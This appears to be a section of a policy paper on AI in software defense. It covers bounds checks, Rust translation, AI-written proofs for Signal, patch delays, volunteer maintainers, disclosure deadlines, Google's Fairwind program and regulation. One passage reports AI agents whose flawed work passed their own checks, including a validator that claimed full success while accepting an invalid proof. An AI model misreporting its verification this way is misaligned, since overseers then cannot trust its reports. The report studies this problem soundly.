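```

The annotation on `dest` means that it points to `room` bytes. Clang, a widely used C compiler, enforces such annotations when a developer turns on the `-fbounds-safety` option. According to *RFC*, the proposal for the option, every pointer then has bounds, either written by the programmer or implied, and a program that fails a check stops before it accesses memory outside those bounds. The compiler also checks calls to the function, so code that passes a 64-byte buffer can't give its size as 200 bytes. This works only if the calling code uses the option too.

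CodeMender, Google's patching agent, can add these annotations as well as repair individual flaws. Google DeepMind used it on parts of libwebp, a common image compression library. The Decoder's *Google's CodeMender is designed to automatically find and fix security flaws* connects this work to CVE-2023-4863, a libwebp flaw that the spyware company NSO Group used to attack iPhones in 2023. The attack was "zero-click": the victim did not have to open or tap anything.

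News reports differ on how much Google claims. The Decoder writes that the new protections could "mitigate or even prevent" such vulnerabilities, while TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities* reports a claim that they would have prevented past exploits. The stronger claim is plausible because the 2023 flaw was a buffer overflow, which the checks catch, but it holds only if the annotations cover the code that contained the flaw. A good test would be to put the old bug back into the annotated library and open a malicious image, much as Google DeepMind later did with old bugs in Signal.

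Stopping an overflow still crashes the program, so an attacker who can no longer use the flaw to take over the program can perhaps shut it down repeatedly. That matters little for a photo album, but could be serious for a hospital scanner or the control software of a power station. Apple's developers can choose whether a failed check in the core of the company's operating systems halts the whole system or only sends a report, according to iossec.tech's *bound checks*, a copy of their documentation. Reporting helps them find out whether the checks interrupt legitimate work, but presumably lets the bad write go ahead.

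The main drawback of annotations is the labor of adding them. LLVM's *Adoption Guide for -fbounds-safety* recommends converting a program one file at a time, because developers have to add annotations and fix the problems the compiler reports. This work seems well suited to an AI agent because it is repetitive, the compiler catches many of the mistakes, and a wrong annotation is more likely to cause a crash than to give attackers a new way in. The checks also take time when the program runs, but LLVM relies on its optimizer to remove those it can prove unnecessary, such as a check inside a loop that already stays within bounds.

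Bounds checks don't cover every memory error. In a "use-after-free" flaw, part of a program keeps using a block of memory after the program has released it. The pointer may still be within its old bounds, but the block now holds other data.

### Hardened standard libraries

C++ programs can get similar checks with less work. C++ has a standard library of containers, such as lists and strings, that keep track of their own size. For speed, the most common way of reading or writing an item traditionally ignores that size. A hardened version of the library compares the two first:

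```cpp
std::vector<char> caption(64);
caption[200] = 'x';     // ordinary library: writes outside the container
                        // hardened library: stops the program
```

A developer can turn on the protection by changing a build setting and recompiling, without annotating any code. It then covers every use of the checked operations, including uses in code that no one has looked at for years. Google has adopted this approach for its own server software. Each check compares two numbers, and the compiler can remove many of these checks.

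A hardened library protects only code that uses its containers. C++ also allows ordinary C pointers, which are common in older programs, so the original `set_caption` would gain nothing. Most use-after-free flaws remain too. A hardened library may also halt a program that has had a small overflow for years without visible harm, so operators need to test the new build before they rely on it.

### Translating C and C++ into Rust

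Rust is a programming language that prevents both overflows and use-after-free errors, unless the programmer opts out. A Rust reference to a block of data includes the block's length, and the program checks each position it accesses against that length. The compiler also tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use the memory after its release. Programmers can switch off some of these rules in sections marked `unsafe`, which they need for tasks such as accessing hardware directly.

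Translating an old C program into Rust sounds like a way to remove its memory errors all at once. How much it removes depends on the translator. A rule-based translator, such as C2Rust, converts each piece of C into the nearest Rust equivalent. For `set_caption`, the result would look roughly like the first of these functions, while a Rust programmer would write something like the second:

```rust
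unsafe fn set_caption(dest: *mut u8, text: *const u8, length: usize) {
    let mut i = 0;
    while i < length {
        *dest.add(i) = *text.add(i);    // the same overflow as in C
        i += 1;
    }
}

fn set_caption(dest: &mut [u8], text: &[u8]) {
    for i in 0..text.len() {
        dest[i] = text[i];              // stops if i is outside dest
    }
}
```

The first function is Rust, but it is no safer than the original. To write the second, a translator has to work out that `dest` and its hidden size belong together, which isn't explicit in the C code. Language models are better than rule-based translators at this kind of guess, but they may also change what the program does. Some researchers therefore start with a rule-based translation and have a model rewrite the unsafe parts, using tests to check for changes in behavior. DARPA's TRACTOR program (Translating All C to Rust) aims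 to automate translations as good as a skilled Rust programmer's.

Benchmarks usually measure whether a translation compiles, whether it passes the program's tests, and how much `unsafe` code it contains. A translation can do well on one measure and badly on another. The first function above would compile and pass any test with short captions, despite being entirely unsafe. A model could also produce safe Rust that drops every caption. A low share of `unsafe` code is only a rough guide to safety, because one bad line in an `unsafe` section can corrupt memory that the rest of the program uses.

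Agents that translate programs have an advantage over agents that patch them. When a flaw is new, a patching agent has no correct patch to compare its own with. A translating agent can compare its work with the original program, which is a good reference except on the few inputs that trigger an old bug. It can run both versions on millions of generated files, but it will miss any difference that doesn't show up on those files.

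### Android's policy for new code

Google has been writing more and more of the new code for Android, its phone operating system, in memory-safe languages (mainly Rust, Java and Kotlin) and leaving most of the old code alone. Google credits this policy with a steep fall in the share of Android's vulnerabilities that are memory errors.

Making new code memory-safe can work even while millions of lines of old C and C++ remain, because new code tends to have the most undiscovered flaws, since people have had less time to find them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year's new C++ code adds 100 memory flaws and that Google finds and fixes half of all remaining flaws each year. The total settles at a level where Google fixes 100 a year. If all new code is then memory-safe and the old code stays in C++, the number fixed falls to 50 in the first year, 25 in the second and about 12 in the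 third.

The share is an imperfect measure, because it also falls if other kinds of flaws become more common. AI may also undermine the assumption that old code is relatively safe, since AI-assisted searches have already found very old flaws in Chrome and OpenSSL. If attackers can search old code as easily as new code, leaving old flaws to disappear over time becomes more dangerous. That is a reason to harden or translate the most exposed old components, such as libraries that open files from untrusted sources, instead of waiting.

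### The proofs for Signal's encryption

Formal verification gives the strongest guarantee. A person or an AI system writes down precisely what a program must do, then proves mathematically that it always does so. For the photo library, they might prove that no photo file can make the program write past the 64th byte of a caption. Fuzzing can't establish this because it tries many files but not every possible one.

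In November 2026, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, applied this to libsignal, the main implementation of the encryption used by the messaging app Signal. Their system worked as follows:

1. An AI agent, guided by people, translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications. Human experts reviewed every one.
2. The researchers used a formal description of AArch64, the instruction set of 64-bit ARM processors. This let them reason about the compiled program, so they did not have to trust the compiler.
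3. A team of AI agents wrote the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.
4. Lean's kernel, the part that checks each logical step, compared the proofs with the approved specifications. The system accepted only proofs that passed.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The news site anoni.net (2026) reports that five people completed the proof work in four weeks without writing any of it by hand. According to the announcement quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), the agents also audited the result and flagged about 1% of the codebase for human review.

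The proofs cover the handshake, in which two people's devices agree on a first secret key, and the Triple Ratchet, which then gives every message a new key. Four of the properties are:

- Handshake secrecy: an eavesdropper can't learn the first key.
- Authentication: each device is really communicating with the holder of the other person's identity key.
- Forward secrecy: earlier messages stay unreadable even if a key leaks later.
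- Post-compromise security: after an attacker steals the current keys, later messages become safe again, as long as the attacker doesn't actively interfere with the next key update.

The proved properties hold against an attacker who may control the network and Signal's servers and may steal long-term keys or everything stored on one side of a conversation. The proofs also rule out any buffer overflow, logic error or compiler bug in the verified code that would break one of these properties.

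EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the researchers verified a small command-line program linked with libsignal, not the whole library or the app on people's phones.

| Area | Inside the proofs | Outside the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The test program, with libsignal version 0.105.4, compiled for Linux | The Android and iPhone apps, and Signal's servers |
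| Conversations | One-to-one chats, with one device per person | Group chats and people with several devices |
| Keys | Agreeing on keys and replacing them | Generating keys, and confirming someone's identity on first contact |
| Basic cryptographic functions | How libsignal uses them | Whether their own code is correct |
| Attacks | Control of the network and theft of keys | Side channels, such as working out a key from timing or power use |

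The results should carry over to the phone apps if the apps run the same protocol code unchanged, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*.

Some of the guarantees also depend on how the proofs represent encryption. One set uses a symbolic model, which assumes that no one can decrypt a message without the right key. Under that assumption, the handshake stays secret even from an attacker with a future quantum computer. Another set uses a computational model, which is more realistic because it allows for a small chance that an attacker breaks the encryption. These proofs consider only attackers with conventional computers. The Triple Ratchet includes a newer component meant to restore security against quantum attackers after keys are stolen. The researchers proved that adding this component makes the system no weaker than before, but they did not prove that it restores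 security against those attackers.

As a check, the researchers restored two long-fixed bugs in separate copies of the code. The system proved that both copies were insecure, which is good evidence that the specifications aren't so weak that any code would meet them. It found no new flaws in the parts of Signal it covered. Experts had already studied the software for years and verified some of it, so this isn't surprising, and the benefit is more about being certain of this version than about fixing it.

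Chaudhuri and colleagues describe these as the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol implementation. The most similar work is probably *Automated Side-Channel Analysis of Cryptographic Protocol Implementations* (2025), which verified a model of the encryption protocol extracted from the WhatsApp Desktop program. That analysis covered some side channels, which the Signal proofs leave out, but its proofs apply to the extracted model rather than the unmodified code.

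### The cost of a proof

Formal verification has existed for decades, but it was too expensive for most software. *SafeJIT* (2026), for example, verified a program of about 6,500 lines of C for two types of processor. This took about 485,000 lines of Lean, or 75 lines of proof for every line of code. The ratio was 45 to 1 for an earlier, simpler version, and it rose mostly because the researchers added optimizations to make the program faster.

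With AI, those lines take much less work to write. A presentation by Lean (2026) describes how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Anthropic's Claude to help verify a safety checker for Move, a language for financial contracts, in 27 working days. Without AI, the work was estimated to take five to six months. Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies, while Claude handled repairs and routine cases. Later that year, the Signal project left all the proof writing to AI agents.

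Keeping the proofs up to date may be manageable too. The Signal proofs apply to one version of libsignal, and its developers will keep changing the code. In *SafeJIT*, a change to one function mostly requires the computer to recheck that function's proof. If the change breaks the proof, a person or program has to repair it first.

Most verified software so far is cryptographic. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a similar effort with Rust, Lean and AI agents. In November 2026, maintainers of existing cryptographic libraries announced Verified Garbage, an experimental library written entirely by language models. Cryptography suits this method because the programs are small and public standards define exactly what they should compute. Most hospital software has no such standard. Chaudhuri has said there is still "a long distance to go" before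 the approach can cover all the world's software, and Google describes it as computationally demanding.

### Flaws that these methods miss

Memory safety doesn't prevent logic errors. If a program lets a clerk open the wrong patient's file, a Rust version with the same logic will too, because the error doesn't involve invalid memory access. A proof could rule this out, but only if someone first specified who may see which file. Developers can sometimes design software to remove other classes of vulnerabilities. For instance, Google's high-assurance web framework seems to prevent most cross-site scripting flaws. Not every kind of mistake has a comparable framework, and an attacker with a stolen password may not need a software flaw.

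A program can be proven to match its specification and still be wrong, because the specification itself may contain errors. The proof also gives people a reason to stop looking for them. Libcrux is a cryptographic library that the company Cryspen has partly verified. In Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), critics of the company report finding three bugs in the verified code, two of them in the specification of ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers.

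AI could make this worse if the same agents write both the code and its tests. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes several cases in which faulty work passed the agent's own checks. In one, a validator reported full success even though its rules accepted an invalid proof. Independent review and testing caught these faults. The agent that combined the pieces did report that some of its own checks tested nothing, such as a comparison that compared no files because the file names were wrong. The researchers conclude that only checks the agents cannot influence count as evidence.

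The Signal researchers followed much the same principle by having people approve the specifications and Lean check the proofs. Nobody has to read the six million lines, but people do have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, where a subtle mistake could undermine the result. That is about two and a half paperbacks, based on an estimate of 10,000 lines per book by a commenter on Schneier's blog.

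Another weak point is the boundary between verified and unverified code. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that over the past decade the company's researchers repeatedly saw bugs in unverified wrappers and interface code, while large verified components stayed free of them. The critics dispute how free of bugs the verified parts are, but both accounts support testing the whole product. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) recommends combining proofs with tests on known answers, tests against other companies' software, and timing measurements. Apple also uses conventional testing and independent review alongside proofs for its cryptographic library.

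Speed is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Bounds checks slow programs down somewhat, so a developer may leave them out of the code that runs most often, which sometimes handles an attacker's input. But verification can make programs faster. In Verified Garbage, language models can write elaborate, hand-optimized processor instructions that would normally be too risky, because a proof confirms that the result is still correct.

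Old devices are a much harder problem. All four methods require someone to rebuild the software, and a rebuild affects far more code than a one-line patch, so it needs more testing. A ten-year-old medical scanner may not have enough memory for the extra checks, and its maker may have lost the tools that built its software or no longer exist. If the software can't be rebuilt, the hospital can disconnect the scanner from its network, replace it, or leave it connected with every flaw it had when it was sold.

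## Who fixes the flaws and installs the patches

A patch protects a machine only once the corrected program is running on it, and several people have to act first. After the photo library's maintainer accepts a patch, the project releases a new version. Distributors, which package software for systems such as Linux, and device makers, such as the scanner's manufacturer, then build that version into their own products. The operator, here the hospital's IT department, installs the update. Finally, a user may have to restart the program, because it keeps using the old code until then.

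The patch gap begins when the fix becomes public, so it doesn't include the time a maintainer takes to write the patch. The hospital's gap of eleven weeks might consist of seven weeks at the manufacturer and four weeks waiting for a free afternoon to install the patch.

The average delay in installing a fix can hide the systems most at risk. If 90% of hospitals install a fix in one day and the rest take a year, the average is about 37 days, which describes none of them. Attackers can look for the hospitals that take a year.

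### How 1,000 reports shrink

Suppose AI tools send out 1,000 reports, each about a different program that runs on 100 systems. The table shows what happens to the reports over 90 days. All the figures are invented.

| Who acts | What they do | Flaws still on track | Systems affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | Sends 1,000 reports | 1,000 | – |
| Maintainers | Confirm 80% as real, new flaws | 800 | 80,000 |
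| Maintainers | Accept a correct patch for 60% of those | 480 | 48,000 |
| Projects | Release 90% of the patches | 432 | 43,200 |
| Distributors and device makers | Ship half of the released fixes | 216 | 21,600 |
| Operators | Install them on half of the systems | 216 | 10,800 |
| Users | Restart 90% of the updated systems | 216 | 9,720 |

Only about 12% of the 80,000 vulnerable systems end up protected, although no one in the table does especially badly. If the finder sends 2,000 reports but the maintainers still have time for only 480 patches, the same 9,720 systems are protected, which is about 6% of a larger total. If device makers and distributors shipped every released fix, the number of protected systems would double to 19,440.

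### The load on volunteer maintainers

The volunteers behind FFmpeg, the free video software that Chrome, Firefox and YouTube all use, have publicly objected to the work created by flaws that AI finds. FFmpeg's funding application credits the voluntary work of thousands of people over 20 years. Google's bug-finding agent, Big Sleep, found several flaws in FFmpeg, which Google reported to the project in August and September 2025. PiunikaWeb's *Google vs FFmpeg* (2025) reports that most were of low or medium severity and that they came without patches.

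One of the flaws was in code for a video format from LucasArts. As It's FOSS reports, FFmpeg's maintainers said their patch concerned the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault 2*, a game from 1995. They fixed the flaw but called the report "CVE slop". According to Slashdot's summary, they demanded that Google either fund the project or stop burdening its volunteers.

The age of the game is a weak argument, because an attacker chooses which file to send. A website that accepts any video could run the old decoder on a malicious upload, even if none of its users has heard of the game. Operators can remove decoders they don't need, but only if they know about them. The complaint about labor is much stronger, because Google had the money and expertise to write the patch, while the volunteers had to put other work aside to do it. Google now attaches patches to some OSS-Fuzz reports, which partly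 answers the complaint.

Volunteers can also leave. Nick Wellnhofer, who maintained libxml2, a widely used library for reading XML files, stepped down in 2025 after complaining about how many hours he spent each week on unpaid security work. When a maintainer leaves, the project can produce fewer patches even as it receives more reports.

At the end of January 2026, the maintainers of curl, which an enormous number of programs use to transfer data, stopped paying people for finding flaws because the bug bounty attracted worthless AI-written reports, but the problem continued. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) reports that since October 26 curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, citing an "avalanche" of reports.

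By then, many reports came from capable models. In May, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described five "confirmed" findings from Anthropic's Mythos model, of which one low-severity vulnerability remained after hours of checking. Of 34 published reports in a later batch, curl rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has persistently criticized Anthropic's program. Still, curl is only one project, and an unusually well-examined one. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that open-source projects in general have gone from receiving mostly slop to receiving high-quality reports.

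Even a real flaw takes longer to handle if its severity rating is wrong. VulnCheck cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If about nine in ten reports are rated high or critical, a volunteer with little time can't use the ratings to choose what to fix first.

Technology companies help pay for this work. In March 2026, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and others gave a combined $12.5 million to open-source security efforts at the Linux Foundation. By November, Anthropic alone had reported flaws to 680 projects. Split evenly among those projects, the money would come to about $18,000 each, enough for some months of part-time help.

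### Disclosure deadlines

A disclosure deadline is the date on which a finder will publish a flaw, whether or not a fix exists. It discourages companies from ignoring a report for years while their customers stay at risk, but if a maintainer runs late, users are left with a public flaw and no patch. Google's Project Zero team gives maintainers 90 days. Since July 2025 it has also announced which product is affected within a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. FFmpeg's volunteers therefore had to work under public scrutiny almost from the start.

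Disclosure deadlines are getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for all others, starting in 2027. Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic is making the change because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

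Keeping a flaw secret for longer is riskier when others are more likely to rediscover it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of someone else finding a given flaw is 0.1% a day. The chance is then about 3% over 30 days and 9% over 90, so the extra time adds little risk. If AI raises the daily chance to 1%, the figures become 26% and 60%. Someone else would then probably find the flaw within 90 days, and that person might be an attacker.

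Some evidence suggests that rediscovery is already common. VulnCheck's count of duplicates among Anthropic's findings rose from 2 in early September to more than 1,600 in early November. VulnCheck blames the wait, during which other people find and fix the same flaws, though some duplicates may have other causes.

A shorter disclosure deadline does not give maintainers more time to fix flaws. Even software vendors with paid staff took well over 30 days on average to fix a flaw in Project Zero's 2021 figures. If repair times stay the same, more flaws will become public before anyone has fixed them under a 30-day deadline. Such a deadline makes most sense when the finder also supplies a good patch.

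### Repairs at Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic's public ledger shows in unusual detail where reports get stuck. It records flaws that Claude models have found in open-source software, mostly through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. On November 2 it listed 37,966 findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites VulnCheck's count that Anthropic had marked 217 of them as fixed and reported another 4,866 to maintainers. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

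The number of repairs is probably higher than 217. KIberblick compared VulnCheck's article with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws, about one in eight, as patched by the projects concerned. These include some flaws in projects whose maintainers never replied to the report. Many maintainers had also had less than two months to fix the flaws, because Anthropic made 4,613 findings public between September 8 and November 2, according to VulnCheck. A fair test would follow the reports from a single month and count the repairs half a year later.

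Most of the 37,966 findings have not reached a maintainer. Outside security firms have checked only 6,376 of them, and Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step". Its new service, OSS Scanner, partly avoids this step by sending unchecked reports to projects that ask for them. Those projects get regular free scans, but their maintainers have to check the reports themselves.

Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the company fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and that Microsoft credits language models for the volume. Microsoft owns the code, pays the programmers who repair it and distributes updates through its own system, whereas Anthropic has to persuade hundreds of independent projects, many of them run by volunteers, to make repairs.

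The comparison is rough because Microsoft's total counts flaws in its own products no matter who found them, while the ledger leaves out flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software. The comparison still suggests that AI can greatly speed up repair when one organization controls both the code and the staff.

As more flaws are disclosed, the organizations that install patches have more work to do. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 flaws of high or critical severity that notable organizations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. A hospital, for example, has to work out which of these flaws affect its systems before it can install the patches.

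### From release to installation

Google's own cloud services and browser require the fewest steps between writing a fix and installing it. Google writes the fix for a cloud service and installs it on its own servers, so customers don't have to do anything. Chrome downloads updates automatically, but the user has to restart it to apply them. Chrome's source code is public, so attackers can sometimes read a fix before users receive the update. Google moved to weekly security updates in 2023 to shorten this delay, which had averaged about 15 days.

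In July 2026, BeyondTrust fixed serious flaws in its remote-access software, which many hospitals use. H-ISAC's *BeyondTrust Patches Critical Authentication Bypass Flaws in Remote Access Software* (2026) reports that the company updated its cloud customers automatically. Customers who ran the software themselves had to install the fix, and nearly 2,000 of their copies were still reachable from the internet.

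Patching Android phones from other makers involves more companies. Google writes patches for the shared parts of Android and tells manufacturers about flaws at least a month before making them public. Each manufacturer then has to adapt the patches to its own version of Android and test them on its phones, and a mobile carrier may test them again. Google can update some components directly, but a phone whose maker has stopped supporting it will miss many of the other fixes.

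A volunteer-run library has the least control over what happens after release. FFmpeg's maintainers can publish a new version, but they have no list of the programs and devices that contain the old one. The makers of those products may not have a complete list of the components in them either.

Hospitals have to install patches that other organizations write. After a federal warning in November 2026 about a flaw in Java, a programming platform used in many products, hospital IT staff checked internal networks, medical devices and programs exposed to the internet, then applied Oracle's fixes, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026). The American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser described it as a race to "patch before they hack". The association knew of no harm to hospital operations beyond the work of responding. Hospitals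 can evidently move fast when a warning is urgent enough, but they could not do this for 1,300 serious flaws a month.

Finding a flaw in a medical device may not be enough to protect it. Galois, a research company, points out that a custom patch for one hospital could conflict with the manufacturer's later updates. A hospital that uses AI to write its own fix for a scanner might then be unable to install the official updates. Galois suggests microsegmentation, which divides a network into small sections so that each device can communicate only with the systems it needs. This makes the flaw harder for an attacker to reach but doesn't remove it.

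Power utilities have similar equipment and even fewer chances to stop it. A controller in a substation may run for years between planned outages, and a faulty update could cut off customers' power. An operator may reasonably decide that installing a patch now is riskier than waiting. AI could help by testing updates on a simulated copy of the equipment, but someone would first have to build an accurate one.

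### How attackers use published patches

Working out a flaw from its patch used to take skill and patience. In the photo library, the clue would be the one added line that rejects long captions. A language model can compare the old and new versions of a popular program after every patch.

Google's threat researchers reported in November 2026 that attackers had built a framework called exploit_agent, which the researchers found on an exposed server. As Riley (2026) describes in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, the framework continuously compared web applications before and after each patch, used language models to draft an exploit for any flaw it identified, and ran the exploit without waiting for a person. In its previous quarterly report, Google had found no fully autonomous attack system in use against real targets.

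The same server held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. But the server also held tools for guessing passwords, so some of the data may have come from simpler attacks. The server is still strong evidence that attackers have automated turning patches into exploits, but much weaker evidence about how often the exploits worked.

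Other cases show how little time operators now have to install patches. Security researchers used language models to produce working exploits for two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably used AI-built exploits hit hundreds of organizations.

The same thing happened with medical software. OpenEMR is a free patient-records system that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) explains that VulnCheck published a batch of OpenEMR flaws on November 8, 2026, and set up decoy copies of the vulnerable software in seven countries. The first attacks arrived the next day, and the decoys recorded over 1,000 by the end of the month. *Attackers move swiftly to exploit flaws in OpenEMR* (Starks, 2026) reports the same timing. A clinic that updates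 its software once a month would have been weeks too late. The decoys were deliberately easy to attack, so the count doesn't show how many real clinics lost data.

Patches can't realistically be kept secret, because operators need them and attackers can compare the compiled program before and after the patch, even without the source code. Google's researchers expect attackers to find it more efficient to work from published patches than to search for unknown flaws. If so, fixing a flaw could leave operators who are slow to install the patch worse off, at least when no attacker would have found the flaw otherwise. Maintainers should still publish fixes, but the benefit depends heavily on how fast operators install them.

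### The Fairwind Program

Fairwind, Google's early-access program for defenders, began with more than 650 partners. Flynn says the program gives priority to governments and national cyber authorities, technology platforms whose software many others rely on, and operators of critical infrastructure in healthcare, telecommunications, energy and finance. Partners can use Google's cyber models inside CodeMender.

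Google DeepMind checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct before granting access. A partner may give access only to its internal cybersecurity, incident-response or penetration-testing teams, must track what they do, and can't share or resell the access. Staff must log in with a method that resists phishing. Applications go through a Google Cloud account team, so an organization must be a Google Cloud customer to apply.

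These rules make sense for models that can write exploits. In October, Google gave Fairwind defenders a version of Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails, and on October 28 it began giving the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon to a selected group of them. KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) points out that Wiz, Google's cloud-security company, had used Argon to find flaws in the web language PHP by August 19, almost two months before the general release. Wiz therefore had a much longer head start than Fairwind partners, who got roughly two weeks.

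Wiz also used Argon in Scan for Good, a free program that finds and fixes dangerous exposures in critical public infrastructure. The model found a critical flaw in healthcare software that hospitals use worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier frontier models had missed it. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, notes that Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had patched it. Bruce (2026), in *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*, could not name the vendor either. Google has good reason to withhold the name while hospitals are still at risk, but outsiders therefore cannot tell whether its best example of helping hospitals led to a fix.

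Fairwind is the closest Google has come to the proposal in Section 5.7 to help companies such as power utilities patch their vulnerabilities. It goes further than the paper in some ways, with named conditions, real partners and a product. But CodeMender changes source code, and a utility mostly runs other companies' programs, whose source code it doesn't have. It needs its suppliers to ship fixes and its own engineers to find time to install them. A utility's security may therefore benefit more from the technology platforms in Fairwind than from the utility joining itself. Google reports the number of partners but not how many systems they have patched or how quickly, which would be a better measure.

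Small organizations mostly fall outside the program. A rural hospital that hires a contractor for its security has no internal team to receive access, and the ban on sharing seems to rule out passing that access to the contractor. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, so most would be left out even if all 650 partners were American hospitals. Volunteer maintainers also rarely have a Cloud account team to contact.

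Any paying Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with publicly available models. Google Cloud also sells AI Threat Defense, which combines Gemini, CodeMender, Wiz's ranking of the most urgent risks and advice from Mandiant. Google's charity, Google.org, has spent $36 million on 35 clinics that have given free, hands-on help to over 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and local utilities, or about $29,000 for each organization. The clinics may be the most useful part for a small hospital, because someone can visit, find a forgotten server and help install the update.

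### Policy proposals and legal duties

Google's policy proposals are mainly about making AI available to defenders. *Secure, Empower, Advance*, a Google paper from February 2024, asked governments to support secure AI systems, avoid rules that would hold back defenders while attackers kept innovating, and encourage joint research. At Fairwind's launch, Flynn said Google would also work with governments and developers of open-weight models to balance open access against security. These proposals could give a utility better tools, but they would not require its suppliers to release fixes.

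The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does create such an obligation for most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From December 11, 2027, they will also have to provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. In the earlier table, this would mostly raise the share of released fixes that device makers ship.

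The act is also relevant to FFmpeg's complaint, because a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component of its product will have to report it to the maintainer, repair it in the product and share any fix it has written. These duties would probably cover the parts of FFmpeg that Chrome includes, but not a decoder that Google tests and doesn't ship. The act exempts volunteers who don't sell their software. It also exempts medical devices, which have their own EU rules, so it doesn't directly protect the hospital's scanner.

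American rules for medical devices have a different gap. Since 2023, a company seeking approval for a new connected device has had to submit a plan for providing patches, but a scanner approved ten years ago can stay in use without one.

Duties on operators tend to be looser, because regulators know that a rushed update can cause an outage. The EU's NIS2 directive requires hospitals, energy companies and others to manage their cyber risks but sets no general deadline for installing a patch. In the United States, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalog of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Civilian federal agencies have to fix those flaws by set dates, but private hospitals don't. The catalog can also lag behind attacks. Baines found none of the OpenEMR flaws in it on December 4, almost four weeks after the attacks began.

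North American power companies have one of the more exact rules for patching. For their more important control systems, they must review security patches at least every 35 days, and then have another 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a plan for reducing the risk without it. A utility could follow the rule and still leave a flaw open for 70 days, or longer if it chooses the plan.

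## Whether software defense keeps pace with attack

The offense-defense balance compares the resources needed for a successful attack with those needed to prevent one. Google DeepMind hopes that AI will shift this balance in defenders' favor. But attackers use AI too, so a hospital that patches its software twice as fast as it did last year could still be easier to break into.

Arguments about the balance often mix up three questions:

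- Who gets a capability first? A company may let defenders use a new model months before attackers can get anything similar.
- Who gains more from the same capability? The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools for detecting software flaws may also help attackers find and exploit them.
- Who can act on it faster? An attacker can use an exploit the day it works, while a hospital may wait weeks to install the patch.

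*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of "offense-defense balance", including how much damage attacks do, how difficult they are and how much incentive either side has to attack. It concludes that asking which side the balance favors is probably not very useful, since the goal is to push it further toward defense either way. This is reasonable advice for a security team. But Google recommends lighter protection for some model weights partly because it expects society's defenses to adapt, so it needs some idea of where the balance will end up.

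### How the balance changes as both sides invest

According to the summary in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found in 2019 that when cyberattackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment tends to help attackers if overall investment is low and defenders if it is high. AI acts much like extra investment because it lets both sides do far more searching for vulnerabilities for the same money.

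A simple model shows why this could happen. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker and the defender search separately, each has the same chance p of finding any given flaw, and the defender fixes everything it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender missed it, which has a probability of p × (1 − p). The chance that the attacker ends up with at least one usable flaw is then:

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^N

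| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's chance with 10 flaws | Attacker's chance with 1,000 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 61% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 9% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 10% |

When an attacker and a defender each find only a few of a program's flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so nearly every flaw the attacker finds still works. Giving both sides better tools helps the attacker until each finds half of the flaws. After that it helps the defender, who has already fixed most of what the attacker finds by the time both can find nearly every flaw. But if the program has 1,000 flaws, the defender sees almost no benefit until it finds more than 99% of them.

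The assumption that defenders fix everything they find is unrealistic. If they fix only 90% of the flaws they find, each flaw has a 10% chance of staying open even when they find them all. An attacker who also finds every flaw would have a 65% chance of success against the program with ten flaws, and better search tools for the defenders could not lower that chance.

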